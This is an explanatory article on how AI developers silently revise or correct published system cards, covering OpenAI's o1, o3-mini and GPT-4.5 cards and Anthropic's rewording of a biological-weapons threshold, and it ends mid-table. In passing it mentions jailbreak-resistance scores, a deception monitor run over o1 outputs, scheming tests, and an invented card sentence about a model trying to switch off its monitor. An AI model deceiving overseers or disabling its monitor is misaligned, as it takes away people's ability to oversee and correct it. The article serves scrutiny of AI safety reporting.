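# Silent revisions and post-publication corrections to AI system cards and reports

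## What a system card is, and what counts as a silent revision

A system card is a report that an AI developer writes and publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what safeguards it has. Some developers call it a model card. The developer decides what the card includes and keeps it on its own website, where it can change the text at any time. Some changes come with a dated note, but others have no note, and readers can find them only by comparing the page with an older copy.

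Researchers proposed model cards in 2018 as short, readable documents that explain what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued that risk arises across the whole product, including its data and interface. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025) credits that argument with formalising the system card. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. No common standard sets the contents or format of these documents.

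OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a current example, opens with a log of changes and a seven-point safety summary, then covers training data, responses to harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals), among other topics. OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One finding about misbehaviour is based on a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, which outsiders do not have.

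A launch post is the web page that announces a model, usually with a table of benchmark scores, and is meant to persuade. In its post for Astra, OpenAI said who would get access and included an endorsement from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks. A technical report gives more detail on how the developer built the model and how well it performs, but it may leave out safety. The July 2025 edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, lists a 22-page technical report with no content on safety evaluations. It also notes that Google planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, and to do so for Gemini 2.5 after the series became generally available. Until then, readers had a 17-page model card.

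Anthropic (2026) also summarises its system cards on its Transparency Hub, which refers readers to the full card for complete results. The same score can therefore appear in a card, a summary and a launch post, and correcting one leaves the others unchanged until someone edits them too. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found information scattered over white papers, cards and blog posts, with versioning "ad hoc or entirely absent".

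### Why readers rely on the card

A system card is mainly evidence about a model at the time of its release. OpenAI made this distinction in 2025 when it launched a separate results page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. In the announcement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI said that system cards share safety metrics at launch, while the hub would be updated periodically. Shortly before Astra came out, OpenAI again promised details of its safety, security and alignment testing in the card at launch. There is often little other evidence of whether a developer tested a model before selling it.

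Graders use these documents for facts that only the developer can supply. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the final rounds of safety evaluations for GPT-5 ran on the same model version that OpenAI released. Using GPT-5 would not establish this, because it concerns the order in which OpenAI did its work.

Outsiders often cannot check the results in a system card, even those that sound checkable. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, compares Anthropic's card for two 2026 models with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It also reports similar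 practices across the industry. Readers who cannot repeat a test have only the card's description of it as evidence, so a revision to that description changes the evidence they have.

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, and a system card with the required contents counts as one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The same section of the law requires a large developer that materially modifies its general safety framework, a separate document, to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it sets no matching rule for edits to a transparency report.

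### How a document changes behind its address

The law also requires developers to publish the report on their own websites. To self-host a system card, a developer uploads it to its server under a file name and shares the address. Anyone who follows the address gets the file stored under that name at that moment. If the developer later uploads a different file under the same name, the server sends the new one, and the address in every article, footnote and court filing still works. The old file is gone from public view unless the developer keeps it somewhere or someone else saved a copy.

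A card's web address rarely identifies its version. The address of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card, for instance, contains the model's name but no version number or date. A card may also have more than one official copy. OpenAI published the card for its o3 and o4-mini models as a PDF on its file server and also offers the text as a web page at another address, so it could correct one and forget the other.

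On preprint repositories, where scientists post papers before or alongside journal publication, authors can't overwrite earlier versions. On arXiv, the best known of them, an author who finds a mistake submits a corrected paper as version 2, and version 1 stays where it was. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), a set of questions and answers about such repositories, says that authors may post a revision or a notice of withdrawal, but stresses that in either case all earlier versions remain available for comparison, with their original date-stamps. By contrast, a company that hosts its own document also keeps the record of its versions.

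### Checkpoints and harnesses

A score in a system card applies to one saved state of a model in one test set-up, and both can differ from what a reader assumes.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training, and several checkpoints may share one product name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute then received a newer checkpoint under the same name, which succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap could be partly luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, in 3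 of 10 attempts, that the earlier one could not finish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traced part of a dispute about how strong Mythos Preview was to a difference between checkpoints. Its chart showed an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger version from April. A card may therefore accurately report tests of a checkpoint that customers never use, which is the problem behind the 2024 correction to OpenAI's o1 system card.

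A harness is the software around a model during a test. It gives the model instructions and tools, and controls what information carries over from one step to the next. The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The two runs also used different settings for how long the model reasons, but that explains very little of the gap, since at the maximum setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

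A benchmark score is easy to misuse when it is reported without its harness. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar point about Sol.

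### Changed model, changed text, or an old mistake

When a figure in a card no longer matches what a reader sees elsewhere, the cause is often a change to the model rather than an edit to the card. If a developer updates a model but keeps its name, the unchanged card describes an older version. Mamirov and colleagues found that major capability updates and safety interventions rarely lead to matching updates of the documents. Two cards can also show different scores for the same model name even though nobody has revised either card. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison values for older models may reflect later versions of those models and differ from the values at launch. OpenAI gives a similar warning in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

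In other cases the document was wrong when it was published. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. It made the revision because it had misconfigured the original evaluations, not because of any change in Astra.

The remaining category is changes to the text alone, where the model is the same and no one has found an error in a test. Examples include a softened phrase, a new caveat, or a removed chart. These changes can be improvements, but they are the hardest to judge from outside because no new measurement explains them. The categories overlap, since correcting an old mistake also means changing the text, but a reader still needs to know which one applies. A card for a superseded checkpoint needs an addendum (a separate document that supplements the card and leaves its text alone), while a false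 number needs a correction and a removed warning needs an explanation.

### Five questions to ask of any revision

Academic publishing has not solved this either. Journals can retract a paper or attach a brief erratum that later readers may miss, but, as *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) complains, they have no standard way to tell readers which section changed, how and why. Turned into questions, the missing information makes a usable test:

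1. Is there a notice that the document has changed?
2. Does the notice give a date?
3. Does it state what changed?
4. Does it give a reason?
5. Can a reader still get the earlier copy?

A notice prompts readers to look at the card again. Anyone who has already quoted the card can use the date to work out whether they read the earlier text. A statement of what changed saves them a line-by-line comparison, and the reason shows whether the card was revised to cover a new checkpoint or to correct a mistake. Readers can check all of this against the earlier copy, and without it they have to take the developer's word.

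A marked correction is a change that the document itself declares, stating at least the date and what was changed. A silent revision is a change to the substance of a published document made without notifying readers.

Suppose a developer makes three edits to a system card. It fixes forty spelling mistakes and tells nobody. It changes the model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 91% to 87% and adds a dated note giving both numbers. It deletes the sentence "In two of fifty runs the model tried to switch off its monitor" and adds a dated note that reads "minor edits for clarity".

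| | Forty spelling fixes | Score changed | Risk statement deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | Yes | Yes, but misleading |
| Date | No | Yes | Yes |
| What changed | No | Yes | No |
| Reason | No | No | In name only |
| Earlier copy | No | No | No |

The spelling fixes fail every question but do no harm, because they change nothing of substance. The new score is marked as a correction but not explained. A reader knows that 91% became 87%, but the cause could be a rerun on another checkpoint, a different harness or a typing error, and each would mean something different for the card's other figures. The deletion is by far the worst of the three, even though it is only one edit against forty spelling fixes and does better than they do on the questions. Readers can at least see an added sentence, but a deleted one leaves no trace in the current text, so they can't notice the change without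 the earlier copy.

Whether the deletion counts as silent depends on what one accepts as notice. *Academ-AI* (2024), a study of undisclosed AI use in scholarly papers, describes a similar real case. A publisher removed "Regenerate response", a chatbot button label left in the text, from an article and added a statement that it had republished the article with minor changes that did not affect the academic content. The statement did not name the changes. *Academ-AI* classes this as closer to a "stealth correction" than to a formal one. The same reasoning fits the invented card, because its note mentions clarity but not the removal of a safety finding.

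"Silent" means only that the revision came without notice, not that anyone intended to deceive. An employee who corrects a wrong figure and uploads the new file without noting the change has made a silent revision, even though the card is now more accurate. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers, safety staff and communications teams who typically work independently of one another. In such a company, a notice can easily be left out without anyone deciding to omit it. Comparing two copies of a card can show that the text changed without notice but not why, so a charge of concealment needs other evidence.

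## The o1 system card and the models its tests were run on

After publishing the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI added a section, with a dated footnote, that lists the checkpoints it had tested. It also rewrote other passages without telling readers. The added section dealt with a question raised on launch day about whether the results labeled "o1" came from the model that customers were using.

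o1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024 together with a smaller model, o1-mini, and published a card for the pair. On December 5, OpenAI (2024) released o1 itself and a 49-page PDF, the *OpenAI o1 System Card*.

### The results published on December 5

A large part of the PDF covers tests for catastrophic risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for such risks, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy. It could deploy a model only if the version with safety training rated medium or below. OpenAI rated o1 medium for weapons and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and autonomy, the same ratings it had given o1-preview.

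Several of the scores behind these ratings were lower than o1-preview's:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| Machine-learning contests, bronze medal or better within ten attempts (MLE-bench) | 37% | about 24% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
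| Questions on laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 36% | 33–34% |

The hacking challenges come from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each challenge. It said o1 scored lower than o1-preview largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. This is odd, since a finished model would normally follow instructions at least as well as its preview.

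Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, posted the same day that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that the released o1 should do better than the checkpoint behind the machine-learning scores. In another thread, Roon said that the Preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the actual o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the document. Roon answered that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the Preparedness tests were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to measure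 its abilities precisely.

*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), a long critique by Zvi Mowshowitz, records the exchange. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had drafted a review of the card before he learned about the checkpoints. In it he refused to believe the autonomy results, because they implied that o1 was a poor model and it plainly wasn't. On December 11 he sent the draft to OpenAI and asked which parts of the card described the full o1 or o1 pro (a stronger version released at the same time). By the afternoon of December 13 he had received no substantive answer.

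Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from the outside testers' reports, OpenAI had no proper system card for o1. The Preparedness tests were meant to find dangerous capabilities before release, but OpenAI had run them on a weaker model and published the results under the stronger model's name. He also criticized OpenAI for eliciting too little of the capability of the checkpoint it tested. He argued that some of the scores were so low that he would not have trusted them as a measure of even a weaker version.

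### What OpenAI added on December 19

OpenAI (2024) also publishes the card as a web page, and a later copy of that page has a section called "Scope of testing". A footnote to the section reads "Section added after December 5th on 12/19/2024". In the section, OpenAI names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and says which one it used for each group of tests.

| Tests | What the PDF told readers on December 5 | Checkpoint named on December 19 |
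|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination, bias | "o1" | o1-dec5-release |
| Chain-of-thought safety | "o1", though some outputs came from o1-preview | o1-dec5-release |
| Multilingual performance | "o1" | o1-dec5-release |
| Outside red teaming (attempts by invited experts to make the model misbehave) | Various snapshots | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Preparedness tests | A "near-final" model | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

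The tests that decided whether OpenAI could deploy o1 ran on a checkpoint that it did not deploy. OpenAI says that the releases after the near-final checkpoint were better at following formats and instructions, that these were incremental changes made late in training, and that the base model stayed the same. It says it had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable for these improvements". It gives no reasoning beyond the description of the changes, and the section contains no new test results.

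By then the card was out of date again, because OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on December 17. According to a second footnote, the card covers only the two listed checkpoints, not the new model or any later one. The main text is less clear. OpenAI refers there to "the releases thereafter", and a reader could take the plural to mean that the earlier risk tests also apply to the December 17 model.

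By the five questions in the previous section, this is a marked correction, though an incomplete one. The page has a notice, a date and a statement that OpenAI added a section. OpenAI gives no reason for the addition, which does not mention the public complaints. OpenAI also does not provide the earlier text. The link under the heading "Previous version" at the foot of the page leads to the September card for o1-preview, which is a different model.

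### How the criticism holds up

OpenAI had disclosed more on December 5 than its critics noticed. On page 15 of the PDF, just before the risk results, OpenAI wrote that the model tested as o1 "was a near-final, post-mitigation model" ("post-mitigation" means after safety training). Two pages earlier, it said that METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". It also said that outside red teamers had worked with various snapshots of the model from October to early December. Roon's posts therefore confirmed something already in the card.

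However, few readers could have worked out what this meant for the scores. OpenAI did not say how the near-final model differed from the released one or which results would have changed. A few paragraphs before the "near-final" sentence, it wrote that its testing had included "a final sweep before model launch", which sounds like a test of the final model. The PDF does warn twice that exact performance numbers for the model in production may vary, but the longer warning was standard text that also appears in OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, so readers had no reason to take it as news about a particular checkpoint.

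Mowshowitz was right about the Preparedness tests but went too far in extending the complaint to the whole card. He inferred that the refusal and jailbreak tests had not used the released o1 either, partly because o1 showed no improvement over o1-preview on them. According to the later section, those tests did use the released o1. In the PDF, o1 scored 0.72 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to known jailbreaks, against 0.84 for o1-preview. Mowshowitz hoped that the released o1 had reversed this drop, but if the later section is correct, 0.72 was the released model's score.

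He made the opposite mistake about METR. Its results impressed him, and he presumed it had worked with the finished model, but according to the PDF, it had not. OpenAI does not mention o1 pro in either copy of the card, so his question about that version cannot be answered from them.

The later section is not fully reliable itself. In it, OpenAI states that the chain-of-thought safety evaluations used o1-dec5-release. Further down the same page, however, OpenAI describes running an automated deception monitor over 100,000 artificial prompts "with o1-preview completions", then reports that the monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses". It also used o1-preview to check whether summaries of the chain of thought introduced harmful content, and reports a rate of 0.06%. Either the new section is wrong about these tests or OpenAI left old descriptions in the body. The claim about the refusal tests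 comes from the same sentence of the section, though nothing elsewhere in the card contradicts it.

### Do results from an earlier checkpoint carry over?

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the base model most of its knowledge, and post-training shapes how the model uses that knowledge. OpenAI argues that both checkpoints share a base model and that the later post-training only improved how well the model follows formats and instructions. If the model learned nothing new about biology or hacking between the two checkpoints, findings about its abilities in those subjects should still hold.

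These tests measure what a model gets done, so a model that handles its instructions badly scores lower. In the hacking challenges, o1 had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and had to issue usable commands in each. For some of the autonomy tasks, OpenAI used a simple harness, written for o1-preview and o1-mini, that picks out commands from the model's answer and runs them. In the software-repair test, OpenAI counted a task as failed if the model never produced a valid patch in five tries, even if the model knew the solution but wrote it in the wrong form.

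METR's results, which OpenAI summarises in the card, suggest how large the effect can be. With a simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the harness, o1 overtook the best public model and matched people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, due to problems such as incorrect tool use. At that rate, a model that failed 60 out of 100 tasks would have 42 spurious failures. If better format-following fixed half of them, the score would rise from 40 to 61 without the model learning anything new about the tasks.

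In the PDF, OpenAI attributes most of the gap in hacking scores between o1 and o1-preview to worse instruction-following. But in the section added two weeks later, it describes better instruction-following as a small change that leaves the results applicable. These statements are compatible only if o1's scores could rise without moving it into a higher category.

OpenAI had also rated o1-preview low for cybersecurity, so the released o1 could have closed the whole gap in the table and still matched a model with a low rating. It might have scored even higher, if Roon was right that it beat the preview in every meaningful way. OpenAI gives no score at which low becomes medium, so outsiders cannot tell how much higher it could have scored and still been rated low. For weapons, the next rating above medium was high, which would have barred release. In 34 scenarios, outside experts tried to get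 help with new chemical and biological weapons from a version of o1 without safety training. They rated 22 scenarios medium, 12 low and none high.

A corrected rating would probably not have kept o1 off the market, because OpenAI's own rules allowed it to deploy a model rated medium for cybersecurity or autonomy. Mowshowitz accepted this. He would not have been surprised to see o1 rated medium in more categories, but a high rating would have surprised him. He worried that a later model with high capabilities would go through the same process and be rated medium. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible as a defence of o1's overall rating, but not of the individual scores, which may understate what the released model could do. Rerunning the hacking challenges, of which there were a little over a hundred, would have shown by how much, but OpenAI reported no rerun.

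The practice came up again in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* published an investigation into OpenAI's safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, reports that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate models, according to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that are still being developed, and that OpenAI maintained these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may fairly describe what OpenAI knew. For o1, though, the difference was large enough for an OpenAI employee to tell the public to "mostly ignore" the evaluations and try the model.

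### Other differences between the two copies

The dated footnotes cover only some of the differences between the December 5 PDF and the later web page. The clearest unmarked change is in the description of o1's safeguards. In the PDF, OpenAI described a "preliminary mitigation stack" of new refusal policies, further run-time measures against weapons proliferation, and suspensions for users who misused the model. On the web page, OpenAI builds the section around deliberative alignment, a way of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The section no longer mentions the run-time measures or the suspensions, and the word "preliminary" has been removed.

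The new passage cites a paper on deliberative alignment with the note "Accessed: 2024-12-21", so OpenAI must have edited the page on or after December 21, at least two days after the latest date in its footnotes. No footnote mentions this edit, and the header still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024". OpenAI therefore silently revised its description of its safeguards. The safeguards themselves may well have stayed the same, since OpenAI could have used deliberative alignment from the start and named it only once the paper was out. But readers who now check the page for the protections OpenAI described at launch will find a later list under the launch date.

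Some of the tables in the appendix also disagree:

| Item | PDF | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview's score on StrongReject | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Influence of age on o1-preview's decisions, where the prompt states it | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| o1's own results on discrimination | Included | Missing |
| Refusal of requests for self-harm instructions, o1 before and after safety training | 0.99, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.99 |

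The StrongReject figure matters most because it reverses a comparison. Both copies give o1 a score of 0.72, but o1 appears easier to jailbreak than the preview it replaced in the PDF and harder on the web page. OpenAI may have tested o1-preview again, corrected a mistake in the PDF or mistyped the number on the web page. The other models' scores in the row are the same in both copies, which is slight evidence against a full rerun, but nothing on the page confirms which explanation is right.

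The web page gives the wrong age coefficient for o1-preview, probably because someone moved a digit. The table lists coefficients for gender, race and age, where lower numbers mean that the model gives these less weight, followed by their average. Both copies list an average of 0.20 for o1-preview. The PDF's values of 0.29, 0.24 and 0.07 do average 0.20, but the web page's 0.29, 0.24 and 0.70 average 0.41. The missing rows are a bigger loss because they held the o1 figures. OpenAI still states in the text that o1 does better than the older GPT-4o in implicit cases and worse in explicit ones, and refers readers to the appendix for details, but the o1 figures are no longer there.

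These differences may not all be revisions. The web page and the PDF may have differed from the first day, and parts of the web page look older than the PDF. METR's report is still "forthcoming" on the web page, while the PDF refers readers to it. In the appendix on scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend), OpenAI calls the tested model "o1-redteam" on the web page and "o1" in the PDF. The web page also has a sentence about whether the model would "lie", where the PDF has "deceive". These differences would fit a web page that OpenAI built from a late draft and then updated only in places. A snapshot of the page from launch week could show which differences were there at the start. A copy of the card is also on arXiv, so people who cite "the o1 system card" may be citing different texts.

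### The o3-mini card

OpenAI disclosed the checkpoints for its next reasoning model at launch. OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* on January 31, 2025, and a copy stored that day already contains a "Scope of testing" section. The section lists o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint and o3-mini, "the launched checkpoint", and specifies that "o3-mini" means the launched one unless otherwise noted.

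OpenAI also ran more of its tests on the model it released. The outside red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges used the near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations ran on the final model. OpenAI repeats these exceptions where it describes the red teaming, and dates one of them, a public jailbreaking contest, to January 4. The division makes practical sense, since tests that depend on recruiting people are hard to repeat in the last days before a launch, but a developer can rerun automated ones on a new checkpoint.

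OpenAI repeats in this card the warning about older models' comparison scores that appears in its Astra card. A model's scores can differ considerably between cards. For example, o1-mini's StrongReject score is 0.72 in this card and 0.83 in both copies of the o1 card.

As with o1, OpenAI asserts that the risk recommendations based on o3-mini's near-final checkpoint remain valid for the released model, and again it gives no measurements to support this. The assertion matters much less here, because o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach medium risk for autonomy, and the autonomy tests ran on the released checkpoint.

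## Claims reworded or removed after release

A developer can change the claims in a system card without changing any scores. On February 27, 2025, readers found that OpenAI's system card for its new model, GPT-4.5, called it "not a frontier model". Within hours, OpenAI replaced the file with a version without those words. The edit drew attention because some of OpenAI's safety commitments applied only to frontier models. In a 2026 case, Anthropic did announce that it had reworded a safety threshold, and the dispute was over whether it should have called the change a clarification.

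### The missing sentence in the GPT-4.5 card

In the first file, OpenAI (2025) opened the section on catastrophic risk by stating that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model), and that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 knew more and wrote better than earlier models but had no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's reasoning models. It scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, on most of the risk tests.

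Accounts differ on when the edit happened. A note in TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, marked 2:40 pm Pacific time, places the removal hours after the release. VentureBeat describes the first file as a leak before the official announcement. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that the card was public before the livestream and the launch post, and that the updated card in the launch post lacks the line.

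Replacing a draft that got out early is less serious than rewriting a card people already rely on, so the timing matters. A copy of the first file, saved that day, came from OpenAI's own file server and carries the launch date, and TechCrunch's launch article reported the line as OpenAI's view of its model. Reporters were treating the file as the published card, whatever OpenAI had intended.

The accounts also don't make clear how much of the passage OpenAI cut. TechCrunch mentions only the statement about frontier models. VentureBeat quotes the whole sentence as removed, including the efficiency claim. It also says the final card had other "notable differences" but does not list them. Neither outlet says whether OpenAI kept the explanation that followed.

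OpenAI gave a reason only to the press, when a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the line had turned out not to be accurate. That evening, almost three hours after TechCrunch's note, Kahn (2025) still wrote in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had deleted it "for reasons unclear". The spokesperson's answer is ambiguous because the deleted sentence made three claims. The claim about size was presumably not the problem, since OpenAI still calls GPT-4.5 its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" on the card's web page. Either of the other two could have been wrong. A few paragraphs after reporting the deletion, VentureBeat's article cites a developer who praised the tenfold efficiency gain, one of the claims in the deleted sentence.

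In June 2026, OpenAI's web page *GPT-4.5 system card* had the introduction and the risk ratings, but no notice of the edit, no date or reason for it, and no link to the earlier file. This was a silent revision, even though OpenAI explained it when a reporter asked. The press documented the change better: TechCrunch put a timestamped note at the top of its story, said which words OpenAI had removed and linked to the old file, and VentureBeat attached a copy for readers to download. TechCrunch slightly misquoted the line as "not a frontier AI model", which readers could discover only because the old file was still available.

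### Was it a mistake or a retreat?

There is good evidence for an innocent explanation. The first file has several slips that suggest someone put it together in a hurry. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI compares GPT-4.5 with o1-mini, but the accompanying table has figures for o1. A passage about METR's experiments refers to "our general autonomy and AI R&D tasks", where "our" must mean METR's, so an editor probably pasted in METR's text. The sentence about frontier models also clashed with the rest of the launch materials, and removing it made them more consistent. OpenAI used the heading "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning" in the same file for its account of the model's training, and TechCrunch quotes a similar claim from OpenAI.

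The line may have meant only that GPT-4.5 did not raise the level of danger, and most of the results in the card support that claim. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional-level hacking challenges, compared with the 13% OpenAI had reported for o1, although it did slightly better than o1 on the two easier levels. METR's quick tests put it between GPT-4o and o1. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, rated the risk lower than for o1. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the o1 card at length, accepted OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4.5 brought no new risks.

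OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the line. It was charging 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended the model to be GPT-5. Few companies would want the phrase "not a frontier model" in coverage of the launch of such an expensive model. But nobody has produced evidence that this was why OpenAI removed the line.

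The more important criticism is about the original claim. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out that OpenAI had said its largest model was not a frontier model, despite having made safety commitments that covered only frontier models. If a company can decide that its largest model is not a frontier model, it can also decide which of its commitments apply. Deleting the sentence withdrew the denial but did not establish that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to say officially that it was, and to automatically count any future model trained with more computing power than its predecessors as one.

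There is no sign that OpenAI used the label to avoid its main risk tests. It ran automated tests throughout training and again on the launched model. Instead of doing new human red teaming, it reused adversarial prompts from its work on o3-mini and deep research. It said these prompts were still hard enough to be informative, and did not mention the model's status. The innocent account therefore explains the edit well, but it doesn't answer Ord's objection, because OpenAI still had not told readers how it decides what a frontier model is.

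### Why the word "frontier" matters

"Frontier model" usually means a model at the leading edge of what AI can do, but people measure that edge differently. OpenAI's explanation in the first file relied on capability, and by that measure the reasoning models were ahead. Lambert called GPT-4.5 a frontier model mainly because it was the biggest model the general public had ever been able to test.

Before testing a model, a developer knows how much computing power it used to build it, but it has to test the model to learn what it can do. If a company promises to test its frontier models thoroughly and defines them by capability, it can't tell whether a model requires those tests until it has the results. Mowshowitz's rule avoids this problem, but it also covers some large models that add no new danger.

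In early 2025, OpenAI faced few outside constraints on whether to publish a system card. TechCrunch (2025) reported in April that OpenAI was releasing another model, GPT-4.1, without a system card, although the company had in 2023 called such cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the outlet that the norms for publishing cards were voluntary and that each company could decide whether and when to do so.

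Some jurisdictions now define frontier models in law. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "frontier models" as defined in the California transparency law described earlier, and models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Calling a model "not frontier" in a card does not remove it from a legal category. The wording still matters for voluntary commitments, and for readers who have only the card as a source for how the developer classifies its model.

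### Clarification or revision?

A developer can also change what a card means by changing a definition in another document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before Anthropic treats it as a more serious danger. When Anthropic reports in a system card that a model has not crossed a threshold, that finding depends on the policy's wording at the time.

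Version 3.3 of the policy changed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company documents, the old description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists across the whole development of such a weapon. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26* (2026) describes version 3.3 as the third update to the policy since February.

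In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentioned the change and called it a clarification. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the change is labeled a revision in the policy itself, which he considers the correct word. He had not noticed the new version until he read the 244-page card. He thanks Anthropic for mentioning it there but complains that the company did not do more to alert people elsewhere.

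A change to a rule is a revision, rather than a clarification, if it changes the result in at least one possible case. By that test, Anthropic revised the threshold, making it harder to reach. A model that greatly speeds up the work of a team of competent virologists but cannot do the job of a world-leading one could well cross the old threshold, which was based on helping expert-backed teams. It would not cross the new one, which requires the model to be able to replace the best specialists.

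"Help" is vague, and Anthropic may always have had the narrower meaning in mind when it judged its models, so it could defend its choice of word on that ground. ConductAtlas describes the new wording as more operationally specific, and evaluators may find it easier to apply. But outsiders had only the published text, whose ordinary meaning was broader than that of the new wording. An edit that makes a rule both clearer and narrower should be called a revision, to warn readers that earlier findings may rest on a different test.

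Mowshowitz says the argument for the new threshold is that scarce human expertise is the barrier between a capable group and a novel weapon. He disagrees, arguing that many smaller obstacles add up to a defence and that a well-funded state programme might succeed with second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model would have to manage the whole project to be dangerous. Still, he thinks Anthropic knew what it was doing, and he can see why it might take this position. He objects to the framing and says Anthropic should tell readers if a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

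He believed that Opus 4.8 was not such a model. Anthropic had found it weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz thought the company had judged acceptable except for its hacking abilities. The change of definition probably made no difference to the result for Opus 4.8, but it does affect comparisons between cards. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about six weeks earlier, before version 3.3 took effect. It can therefore report in two cards that a model did not cross CB-2 while using a different definition in each.

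Anthropic had used mild labels for changes of substance before. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic describes two updates from 2025:

| Version | Anthropic's label | What changed |
|---|---|---|
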